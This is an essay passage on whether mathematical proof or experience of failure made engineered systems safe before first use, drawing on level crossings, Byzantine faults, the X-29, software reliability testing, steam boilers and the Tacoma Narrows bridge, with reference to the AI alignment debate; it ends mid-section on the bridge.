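# Mathematical proof and the safety of engineered systems before use: the historical record and its bearing on AI alignment

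## What it means to prove a system safe before use

Engineers can find out whether a machine is safe by calculation or proof before anyone depends on it, or by putting it to use and studying what goes wrong. Most technologies have had some of both. But for a few, the first serious failure does too much harm for engineers to rely on learning from it. When a technology had to be safe from its first use, did mathematics make it safe, or did people still learn from failures?

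Researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) ask this because some of them think that a sufficiently capable AI system would leave no chance to repair a first mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in that field, called a self-improving artificial general intelligence a "world-critical system" in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), and held that such a system might work if people proved it correct and would certainly not work if they didn't. Alignment researchers dispute whether the history of engineering supports that attitude. The worry is older than their field. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) observes that a spacecraft can take ten years and a billion dollars to build and only a few minutes to lose, and concludes that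 engineers need to supplement learning from accidents, the "fly-fix-fly" approach, with more effort to prevent the first one.

### The basic terms

A *formal specification* is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must never do. A proof applies to a *model*, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. *Formal verification* means proving, usually with a machine checking each step, that a model or program meets its formal specification.

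A proof cannot by itself establish that a physical machine is safe. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) explains that a proof is a deductive argument about an abstraction, while "this system is secure" is a claim about the world. Nor can an observation refute a sound proof. The paper's example is the row-hammer attack, in which repeated access to one row of computer memory changes bits in neighbouring rows. Proofs about software had assumed that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The attack violates that assumption, so the software was vulnerable even though the theorems remained true.

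Engineers must therefore also do *validation*, which means checking that the specification fits the real need and the model fits the real world. No proof inside the model can do this. The *verification boundary* separates what a proof covers from what people trust without proof. The *trusted base* is everything outside that boundary that must work for the proof to hold in practice, such as the hardware, the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions) and the proof checker. Engineers can move the boundary. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which documents a verified operating-system kernel, users on some processors no longer need to trust the compiler, because a tool verifies its output. The kernel's hardware model still omits timing channels, which leak secrets through how long an operation takes.

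A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to serious harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, specifies worst-case conditions in the environment. Ladkin, however, argues that the standard definitions of hazard and risk fail on a simple example. Safety differs from reliability. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses, and reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) makes the same distinction, describing system safety as managing hazards and reliability engineering as trying to eliminate component failures.

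A system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The software requirements defined such signals as a sign of touchdown. The software therefore shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson argues that no component had failed, because each did what it was required to do. So a proof that the software met its requirements could have succeeded without preventing the crash.

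### A level crossing, proved safe

Computer scientists have long used the railway level crossing as a test problem for methods of proof. *The Railroad Crossing Problem*, by Gurevich and Huggins, describes a track with sensors that detect trains and a controller that signals a gate to open or close. The gate must be closed whenever a train is in the crossing, and it must be open as much as possible. Without the second requirement, a gate that never opened would solve the problem. The *Timed Automata Benchmark Description* (2020) writes the first requirement as *t* ∈ ⋃ λᵢ ⇒ *g*(*t*) = 0, where each λᵢ is a time interval during which a train occupies the crossing, *g*(*t*) is the position of the gate at time *t*, and 0 means down.

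A smaller version shows the method. It has one track and one train at a time, and its numbers are invented. The barrier comes down within 10 seconds of the sensor detecting a train, and the train takes at least 30 seconds from detection to reach the crossing. The system's state has three parts. The train is away, approaching or on the crossing. The barrier is up or down, and a moving barrier counts as up. A clock, *c*, counts whole seconds since the sensor detected the train. At the start, the train is away, the barrier is up and *c* is 0. Six transitions can change the state.

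| Transition | When it can happen | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Train away | Train approaching, *c* = 0 |
| Tick | Train approaching, and either barrier down or *c* < 10 | *c* rises by 1 |
| Lower | Train approaching, barrier up | Barrier down |
| Enter | Train approaching, *c* ≥ 30 | Train on the crossing |
| Leave | Train on the crossing | Train away |
| Raise | Train away, barrier down | Barrier up |

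Enter has no condition on the barrier because a train at speed cannot stop for an open crossing. A proof that assumed it could stop would not show that the real crossing is safe.

The rule to prove is that a train is never on the crossing while the barrier is up. To prove it by induction, one shows that the rule holds in the initial state and that every transition from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. Engineers check real railway signalling programs in this way. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) calls a property of this kind an inductive safety invariant, and describes software that generates a conjecture to prove for the state updates a program can make. *Why does it fail?* (2026) addresses the similar problem of verifying that a signal shows "proceed" only when it is safe.

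The first attempt at an induction proof for the crossing fails at a state where the train is approaching, the barrier is up and *c* is 30. The rule holds in that state because the train has not yet arrived, but Enter would break it. The crossing can never reach this state, but the induction must still cover it because the rule alone does not exclude it.

We can fix this by proving a stronger statement, with a second clause: *while a train is approaching and the barrier is up, c is at most 10*. We then check both clauses together.

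In the initial state the train is away, and both clauses hold trivially. Detect sets *c* to 0, which is within the limit. Tick happens either with the barrier down, where the second clause does not apply, or with *c* below 10, which leaves *c* at 10 at most. Lower puts the barrier down. Leave and Raise both end with the train away. Enter is the only dangerous step. It requires *c* to be at least 30, but if the barrier were still up, the second clause would mean *c* was at most 10. The barrier is therefore down when the train enters, and Enter does not move it, so the rule holds.

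It holds in every state the model can reach, however many trains pass and whenever they come. Testing could not show this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of trains. The proof uses the physical assumption only once, in the step that needs 10 to be less than 30. Gurevich and Huggins write this condition as *d*<sub>close</sub> < *d*<sub>min</sub>, meaning that the gate must close in less time than the fastest train takes to arrive.

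### What the proof leaves out

The table shows how the model excludes each of these failures. Sensors cannot fail because a train can approach only through Detect, which always starts the clock. The barrier cannot stick because Tick stops the clock at 10 until the barrier is down. This builds in the assumption that the barrier always comes down in time, whereas on a real road time would keep passing while the barrier was jammed. Drivers cannot ignore the barrier because the model contains no cars. The rule mentions only trains and barriers, so a car already on the rails when the barrier comes down does not violate it.

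British railways provide real cases. *Near miss between a passenger train and cars at Norwich Road* (2020), a report by the government's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes one at a level crossing. The crossing's equipment detected trains using an electrical signal that passed through the rails and the train's wheels. On Sunday 24 November 2019 it detected a train and lowered the barriers as intended, but it stopped detecting the train when it was about 28 seconds away. A timer allowed for lapses of up to 16 seconds. This lapse lasted about 24, so the barriers rose with the train 12 seconds away, and two cars drove across. The second cleared the rails less than half a second before the train arrived.

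RAIB concluded that a film on the rails, very probably from fallen leaves, had interrupted the electrical contact. The railway ran no rail-cleaning trains on that line at weekends, and the unworn wheels of a new fleet touched only a narrow band of the rail. Engineers from Network Rail, which owns and maintains the infrastructure, tested the crossing that evening and found it working as designed. But in a statement published with RAIB's *Report 15/2020* (2020), its Chief Inspector, Simon French, called the installation "a poor piece of engineering" and said that only luck had prevented an earlier accident. The incident was not a test of formal verification, but an engineer could have proved that the barriers stay down through any lapse shorter than 16 seconds, and that theorem would still have been correct on the day of the incident.

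The day before, the barriers at the same crossing had stuck *down* after a train passed. Road users had to wait but were not in danger, so the crossing was unreliable but still safe. The drivers at Norwich Road did nothing wrong, since motorists at such a crossing have no duty to look for trains. At another Norfolk crossing in January 2021, safety relied solely on road users telephoning the signaller first. RAIB's *Report 03/2022* (2022) describes how two drivers crossed without calling and narrowly escaped a train, on a day when an accident on a nearby main road had sent extra traffic that way.

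A system can therefore be unsafe even when the proof about it is correct. A *specification error* is a fault in the requirements, such as the missing cars, and it remains even if the builders follow the requirements exactly. An *implementation error* is a fault in turning a sound design into code or hardware. For example, a proof about the design will not reveal that a programmer tied the Raise command to the wrong sensor. The model may also be wrong about the world from the start, or become wrong when the world changes, as when a railway buys new trains. MIRI adds that a published proof may itself contain a mistake, a risk that machine checking reduces.

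The proof is still useful. Murray and van Oorschot say one of its main benefits is that evaluators can stop worrying about large parts of the implementation and concentrate on the assumptions. They sort these into three kinds: conditions that operators can control, expectations about what an attacker can do, and hypotheses about the domain that nobody controls, such as that the hardware performs to its specification. For a level crossing, the first kind is met by scheduled maintenance, including cleaning the rails. The trouble, they suggest, is that people treat the list of assumptions like the fine print of an insurance policy.

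### Three uses of mathematics

People who say mathematics made something safe may mean any of three activities, and those debating alignment often conflate them.

One is calculation with a physical theory. The Norwich Road equipment was designed to detect trains from 1,610 metres away, a distance that engineers based on the warning time and the permitted speed. At 55 miles per hour, a train covers it in about 65 seconds. The arithmetic is trivial and the physics is centuries old. Bridge design applies the same method in a far more elaborate form. Murray and van Oorschot note that civil engineers use mathematics to understand bridges much as verification specialists use logic to understand software, yet nobody describes a bridge as "proved" or "formally verified".

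A proof can show that a design or program meets a specification, as with the six transitions above. It can cover infinitely many cases at once, but it adds no new knowledge of barriers or rails.

Mathematics can also clarify the problem. Gurevich and Huggins point out that if the gate closes more slowly than the fastest train arrives, no controller can guarantee safety. If the railway knows this before anyone writes code, it can move the sensor instead of trying to fix the program. The failed first attempt at the induction was similarly useful because it exposed a fact about timing on which the rule depended. Murray and van Oorschot call this "structured exploration". An unfinished proof provides no guarantee, but they note that on this view it still has value.

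Success in one of these activities is weak evidence for success in the others. A bridge that stands on its opening day supports tested physical theory but provides very little evidence about whether verified programs behave well in service. The usefulness of a theorem about what controllers can't do doesn't show that anyone could have verified a complete railway.

### The evidence, and what goes missing from it

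Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. They include theorems that people proved before building anything, and the histories of boilers, bridges, aircraft, and nuclear weapons and reactors. They also include the service record of software that engineers proved before use, and researchers' searches for faults in it. Accident investigators have traced software failures to their origins. In computer security, attackers look for an assumption in the proof that fails. Researchers have also proved results about AI systems themselves.

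This record is uneven because a disaster leads to an inquiry and a published report, while a hazard removed during design may leave only a revised drawing. Evidence about near misses can also be lost. Network Rail did not report the Norwich Road incident to RAIB, whose staff found it while reviewing the company's daily log. By then, later trains had overwritten the electronic data that might have shown exactly what the equipment detected, and nobody had kept a sample of the film on the rails.

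Counting the disasters that did not happen does not solve this problem. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise a definition that rates an organisation by how often it could have failed catastrophically and did not. They object that one can imagine a failure in every second of a dangerous activity, so almost any organisation would pass, even one with daily accidents. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation. That is sensible for airlines, but a technology on its first day of use has no period of operation to measure, so the historian has to work from surviving designs, calculations and proofs, bearing in mind that failures are much better documented.

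## Mathematical results that bear on safety before anything is built

The proof about the level crossing concerned one controller and one set of timings. Some other theorems establish limits that apply to every possible way of sharing data between computers, every possible autopilot for a given airframe, or every possible test campaign. Engineers can know these limits before they build anything, but they have not always acted on them.

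### Why three computers are not enough

A computer that flies an aircraft has to keep working when part of it breaks. The natural remedy is to install three and use the result that at least two agree on. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that three processors can't tolerate a fault in one of them if the faulty processor sends inconsistent information to the other two. In a note on the paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three were enough. According to a synopsis by the research group RVS, the problem arose at SRI International, a research institute in California, where staff were trying to verify the operating system of SIFT, an early digital flight-control computer.

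Voting works only if the working computers vote on the same data. Suppose computer A reads a sensor and must pass the reading to computers B and C. Lamport, Shostak and Pease set two requirements for this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). All working receivers must settle on the same value, and if A works, that value must be the one A sent. They presented the problem as a story about generals who besiege a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. Engineers have since used *Byzantine fault* for any fault that looks different to different observers.

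B and C can compare what they received from A. The table shows one set of messages for each possible culprit.

| Faulty computer | A sends B | A sends C | C reports to B | B reports to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B receives a 1 from A and a 0 from C whether A or C is faulty, so it must settle on the same value in both cases. When C is faulty, A works and has sent 1, so B must settle on 1. It therefore also settles on 1 when A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C receives a 0 from A and a 1 from B whether A or B is faulty, so it must settle on 0. When A is faulty, then, B and C both work but settle on different values.

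The argument holds for any voting rule, so a cleverer one would not help. More rounds of messages would not help either, since a faulty computer can keep sending each neighbour whatever that neighbour would have received in the other situation.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D, each passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it holds. If A is faulty and sends 1, 1 and 0, all three receivers hold two 1s and a 0, so all settle on 1. If A works and sends 1 but D is faulty, B holds a 1 from A, a 1 from C and something arbitrary from D, so it correctly settles on 1.

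In general, tolerating *m* faulty computers takes 3*m* + 1 computers in total, so one fault takes four and two take seven. Lamport adds in his note that 2*m* + 1 are enough if the messages carry digital signatures, which a relaying computer cannot forge. C could then no longer pass off a 0 as something A had sent. The theorem still holds, but signatures remove one of its conditions, which is usually how engineers get round an impossibility result.

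### Byzantine faults in service

Practitioners were slow to take the problem seriously. RVS suggests that this was partly because the solutions need many processors and a lot of computing time. The talk of traitors can't have helped, because nobody expects a flight computer to deceive deliberately. But a component that is slightly out of tolerance can have the same effect as a traitor.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) collected cases from practice. The most serious, according to RVS's summary, was a series of incidents in the digital control system of a major fly-by-wire airliner (one that links the pilot to the controls electronically), which almost grounded every aircraft of that type.

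A later case shows the mechanism in detail. On 13 May 2008 a Space Shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124 when one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting the remaining two began to disagree as well. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, none of the four was faulty. A diode had cracked in a unit that relayed data to them, which shrank some of the pulses. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so they stopped reading those pulses at different moments as the crack widened.

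Four computers were enough to tolerate this Byzantine fault, but NASA blames the redundancy-management software, whose designers had not handled such faults correctly. Many years earlier, the computers had split two against two in a laboratory after a technician fitted the wrong resistors to a data bus.

A proved component can also fail because of what it depends on. TTP/C is a low-cost data network developed for cars and also used in aerospace. Its method for synchronising clocks tolerated Byzantine faults. When researchers bombarded one of its chips with heavy ions, the whole system failed several times in many thousands of runs. Typically the damaged chip sent a message slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted the message, chips with slow clocks rejected it, and a separate membership service then stopped the two groups from communicating. The synchronisation method would have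 tolerated the bad timing, but it relied on the membership service.

Computers can disagree even when they and their sensors are all working properly. NASA describes a common design in which each computer takes the middle of three sensor readings and blocks any reading too far from the last middle value. Suppose the limit is 10 and the readings are 109, 100 and 91 (the numbers are invented). If one computer samples the middle sensor when it reads 102, it will then block the 91. If another samples the same sensor a moment later, when it reads 98, it will block the 109. The two computers are then working from different data and may stay that way.

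On 14 June 2020 all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes this to the Byzantine generals problem. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, and in *A real-world Byzantine failure* Daniels cites the accident report's finding that the paired channels were not synchronised closely enough, so they read different inputs and disagreed. The 3*m* + 1 rule does not apply directly to a pair of channels that shut down on a mismatch, but the case and the theorem both involve the mistaken assumption that healthy channels must receive the same input.

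Researchers had identified the hazard mathematically about 28 years before STS-124 and 40 years before Taipei. Daniels points to papers by Driscoll on how Boeing designed the 777's flight controls to avoid such failures, so some engineers used the theory in time. For others, the theorem explained an incident after it had happened.

### A limit on every autopilot

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing and corrects it. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, explains a limit on what any such controller can achieve. Stein, a control engineer with long experience at Honeywell, complained that his field had come to worship abstract results and neglect their physical consequences.

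Engineers measure a controller's performance with the *sensitivity function*, *s*. At each frequency *ω*, the size of *s* is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. A value of 0.5 means that the controller halves the disturbance, while a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Bode's integral fixes the total over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln |*s*(*jω*)| d*ω* = π ∑ Re(*p*)

Each *p* on the right is an unstable pole, meaning that a small deviation grows as *e*<sup>*pt*</sup> if nothing corrects it. If the machine and its controller are both stable on their own, the right-hand side is zero.

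The formula holds for every controller that stabilises the machine, whatever method produced the controller. It assumes that the system is linear, with one input and one output, and that the responses of both the machine and the controller die away at high frequencies. The sum includes any unstable poles in the controller.

Because the integral is fixed, reducing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. If the controller of a stable system halves all disturbances across a band 10 radians per second wide, it contributes 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9, to the integral. It must then add the same amount back elsewhere, for example by amplifying disturbances 1.26 times across a band 30 radians per second wide. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but never get rid of it. For an unstable machine the integral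 is positive, so the amplification must exceed the reduction.

Stein argues that a designer can't spread the added sensitivity to disturbances very thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, because the hardware would have to behave exactly as modelled at all of them. Above some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, structures flex and computers can't keep up, so any useful trade-off between frequencies has to be made below it.

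### The X-29

Grumman built the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, for the US Air Force, NASA and DARPA. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds because instability reduces drag and weight. But at subsonic speeds the point where lift acts moves forward, which made the aircraft highly unstable. Stein gives its worst pole as 6 radians per second, so an uncorrected deviation would double about every 0.12 seconds. Flying it without automatic help would be like balancing a one-foot stick.

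Several parts of the aircraft limited the available bandwidth. The sensors worked well up to about 120 radians per second, the aerodynamics were predictable up to about 100, and the actuators that moved the control surfaces worked well up to about 70. The fuselage began to bend at about 40, and the computers, which sampled 80 times a second, could handle signals only up to 30 or 40. Stein takes 40 radians per second as the limit.

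He then assumes a favourable shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second, the range in which the aircraft needed good control, and then stays flat at some value *S* up to 40, so that the unavoidable penalty is as low as possible. The integral over this shape works out as 40 ln *S* − 3. Setting it equal to π × 6 gives

ln *S* = (18.85 + 3) / 40 ≈ 0.55

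and so *S* ≈ 1.73, which Stein rounds to about 1.75. However good the controller, then, it would amplify disturbances by about three-quarters over most of its working range.

Military specifications required a *phase margin* of 45 degrees. The phase margin is roughly how much extra lag the control loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. For this shape it is 2 sin⁻¹(1/(2*S*)), or about 34 degrees, and Stein's more realistic version of the design reached 35 at best. By the same formula, 45 degrees would have required an *S* of about 1.31, which would have meant roughly doubling the available bandwidth to 82 or reducing the unstable pole from 6 to about 2.5. Meeting the specification would therefore have required changes to the airframe or the hardware, because no change to the control software could supply the missing ten degrees.

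The design teams learned of this limit late and accepted it only after heated arguments. Stein says their automated design methods had hidden it from them. Several teams searched for an acceptable controller, but none found one. The aircraft eventually flew under "special specification relief", Stein's term for an exemption from the requirement. It flew successfully for several years, and the stability margins engineers measured in flight closely matched the calculation.

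With a few lines of arithmetic, the engineers could thus have predicted the result of a long and expensive search. But they couldn't determine from the integral whether 35 degrees was safe enough. The 45-degree rule was a convention with some slack, and they had to judge how much of that slack they could give up. For later aircraft, Stein suggests as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth be at least ten times the unstable pole; the X-29's was less than seven times.

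Bode's integral describes a linear system, so it also doesn't cover controls that reach their physical limits. Stein covers this with a separate argument. Suppose a deviation *x* grows at the rate *px*, and the controls can push back at a rate of at most *U*. Once *x* exceeds *U*/*p*, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. So no controller can make an unstable machine safe from every upset. Limits on how fast the control surfaces move have a similar effect. The prototype of the Saab Gripen, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989. The official inquiry had not finished when Stein spoke, but press reports attributed the crash to how the control laws behaved once the surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

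### How long a test would have to run

If theory can't certify a design, engineers might hope to test it until they are confident. For the most demanding requirements, statistics rules this out. Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. After a test with no failures, an engineer who wants 95% confidence can reject any value of *λ* for which such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where

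*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln 0.05 / *t* ≈ 3/*t*

A thousand hours of testing without failure supports a claim that the failure rate is at most about three per thousand hours, but no stronger claim. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the test must run without failure for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. If the system fails once during a test of *t* hours, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 3/*t* to about 4.7/*t* per hour.

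A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has only a one-half chance of surviving another *t* hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examine ways an engineer might try to avoid the long tests needed to measure very low failure rates. Testing several copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculate that a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and that even with 10,000 copies the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

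Another possibility is to extrapolate with a *reliability growth model*, which projects how the failure rate will keep falling as programmers find and remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had reduced the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. But a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on which of six programs they used.

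The limit is much less severe for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. On Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The limit is most severe for software that runs continuously and must almost never fail, such as flight control software. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing before use cannot establish a low enough bound on the failure rate for avionics.

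Even if the software is perfect, a clean ten-year test would not support the claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required levels are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Airliners reached very low accident rates without such tests, but engineers had to rely on other kinds of evidence to put them into service.

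### The reply from redundancy

*N-version programming* is meant to avoid the need to test for one failure in a billion. Three separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. Each program needs only moderate reliability, which testers can measure, and multiplying the programs' failure probabilities should give the much lower rate the system requires.

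Butler and Finelli calculate the effect of assuming independence. If each of the three programs fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, the system would fail about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the same individual failure rates are compatible with any system failure probability from zero to about one in a hundred per hour. Assuming independence can therefore lower the estimated failure probability by a factor of up to a million.

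The assumption that failures are independent is reasonable for hardware that wears out, because engineers can put computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies and shield them from each other. But programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and different people may find the same part of a problem difficult.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment published in 1986. Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities worked independently to write 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version had to pass an acceptance test of 200 typical inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs that simulated realistic use. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have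 failed together on about 170 of the million inputs. The actual number was so much higher that they rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion, which Ganssle quotes, to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". The programs were also far less reliable than flight software has to be. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed the finding, but some evidence is more favorable to redundancy. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 versions of a program, fewer than 12% of them correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both. The compiler researcher John Regehr reports on his blog that his group had never seen two independent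 compilers give the same wrong result on a test. He guesses that compiler bugs lie deep in parts that each team designs differently, whereas the difficulty in Knight and Leveson's problem lay closer to the shared specification.

So separate versions probably do help, though how much depends on the problem, and aircraft makers have good reason to use them. The X-29 carried three analogue backup channels behind its three digital ones, and the Airbus A320 uses different processors and programs that different teams wrote in different languages. Stein adds that dissimilar channels produce slightly different answers even when nothing has failed, which makes voting harder. If engineers instead make the channels exchange data so that their answers match, the communication must be extremely reliable, and the system must again tolerate the faults that disrupted the Shuttle's computers.

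But a designer who wants to claim one failure in a billion hours needs to know the actual rate of joint failure, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low. Experiments can't confirm independence at rates this low, though they can refute it, as Knight and Leveson's did.

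The argument has become topical again because large language models can now write extra versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many such versions, but their low cost is not evidence that they fail independently.

This gives advocates of proof little evidence for their method. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't determine whether redundancy or formal verification produces better software at these extreme levels of reliability. The choice has to rest on extrapolation or on arguments that nobody can test directly.

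### Limits, and hazards nobody listed

Theory is strongest when it shows that something can't be done. A single argument refutes the claim that three computers can always tolerate one Byzantine fault, and no later invention can make the claim true unless it changes the conditions. A team that knows the limit early can still change the design, as the railway could by moving its sensor. It can add a fourth computer, sign the messages, stiffen the fuselage or accept a more stable aircraft. The X-29 teams discovered their limit when most of those choices were no longer available.

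The best theorems of this kind shorten the list of hazards engineers have to consider, but none can show that the list is complete. Lamport and his colleagues assumed that a faulty computer could send anything, so their four-computer solution covers a cracked diode even though the proof doesn't mention diodes. But the solution is guaranteed to work only if at most one computer is faulty. A programming error shared by identical computers would violate that condition by making them all faulty together, and the theorem can't show whether the machine has such an error.

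Testing can easily miss a rare hazard that nobody listed. A hazard that occurs once in ten million hours almost certainly won't occur in a ten-year test, but a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would meet it about once every three years. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, starts from the observation that expensive analyses which claim accidents are improbable enough to permit operation "are so often wrong", and adds that human wickedness isn't the reason.

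## Boilers, bridges and aircraft: hazards found by failure

The engineers who built steam boilers, suspension bridges and aircraft also calculated before they built, and most of their calculations were correct. Accidents happened because of heat, wind or repeated loading that the calculations left out. Engineers then extended the theory, which helped more with some technologies than with others.

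### Steam boilers

The main stress in a cylindrical boiler is easy to calculate. Steam pushes the two halves of the cylinder apart, and the metal along two lines holds them together. If the pressure is *p*, the radius *r* and the wall thickness *t*, the stress is *pr*/*t*. In an invented example, a boiler 40 inches across with quarter-inch plates and steam at 100 pounds per square inch has a stress of 8,000 pounds per square inch, and sound wrought iron can bear several times that. But the formula is useful only to someone who knows the pressure and the condition of the metal in service. On a working steamboat, the water level could fall and expose plates to the fire, which weakened them, and rust thinned others.

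According to American Heritage's *London Bridge Is Falling Down* (2024), a steamboat blew up on the Ohio River in 1816, nine years after Robert Fulton first steamed up the Hudson, and another 230 exploded over the next thirty years. Cities and states passed inspection laws, but nobody was sure what would be safe. In 1824 members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. They had almost no information about boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the resolution died.

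In the same year a group in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute to promote the mechanical arts. The institute began to investigate the explosions in 1830, and Congress soon backed the work. In 1836 the institute published its first report of experiments, made for the Treasury Department. Its investigators studied how water, steam and boiler metals behaved together. They found, for example, that the taps crews used to check the water level were unreliable. They also recommended standards for making, maintaining and inspecting boilers. Congress ignored these standards until April 1838, when the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed perhaps 200 people. Congress then passed a Steamboat Act.

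The statistics don't support American Heritage's claim that the act made steamboats safe. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study, compares explosions and deaths with the amount of steamboat traffic. The 1838 law had no dramatic effect. A law of 1852, which required inspectors to test boilers with pressurized water and to license engineers, sharply reduced explosions at first. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and the study suggests that federally funded research may have mattered more than regulation.

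Knowledge spread slowly. HeatingHelp's *Boiler Explosions* records that in 1872 a trade magazine was still refuting the idea that "explosive electricity" made boilers burst. In Britain the engineer William Fairbairn investigated many explosions. A biography published by Electric Scotland attributes them to bad construction or careless management, at a time when people with little scientific training were making many of the engines. Those builders needed a reason to apply the existing theory more than they needed a new one. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code in 1915, and inspectors could then check a new boiler against common rules before anyone used it.

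### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The roadway of a suspension bridge hangs from cables, and a girder or truss along the deck stops it from bending too much under traffic. In the early twentieth century, designers calculated how stiff this girder had to be with *deflection theory*. Suppose that traffic weighing *p* per foot makes the deck sag by an extra distance *v*. In simplified form,

*EI v*′′′′ − (*H* + *h*) *v*′′ = *p* + *h y*′′

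Here *EI* is the girder's stiffness, *H* is the cable tension due to the bridge's own weight, *h* is the extra tension due to traffic, and *y* is the cable's original sag. Each prime marks a derivative along the span. An older theory omitted the second term, which represents how a taut cable resists changing shape.

This term matters more as bridges get longer. For a load that presses one half of the span down and lifts the other, the ratio of the girder's resistance to the cable's is *EI*(2π/*L*)²/*H*, where *L* is the span. If the weight per foot and the proportions of the cable stay the same, *H* is proportional to *L*, so doubling the span reduces the ratio to one-eighth. Designers concluded that a very long bridge needed only a light girder.

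Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer, took this reasoning further than anyone before him in his bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State. According to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's transport department (WSDOT), the bridge's girders were 8 feet deep, or 1/350 of the main span, and its deck was only 1/72 as wide as the span was long. Clark Eldridge's earlier design had a truss 25 feet deep, but he later said that he and his colleagues had been told solid girders would be practical and cheaper.

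The equation is correct for the loads it covers, but it has no terms for time or moving air. Designers allowed for wind only as a steady push. The finished deck moved up and down so much that drivers saw oncoming cars disappear and reappear, yet almost nobody expected it to collapse. American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down* reports that an insurance agent, confident the bridge would stand, pocketed the $70,000 premium on an $800,000 policy and was jailed for it.

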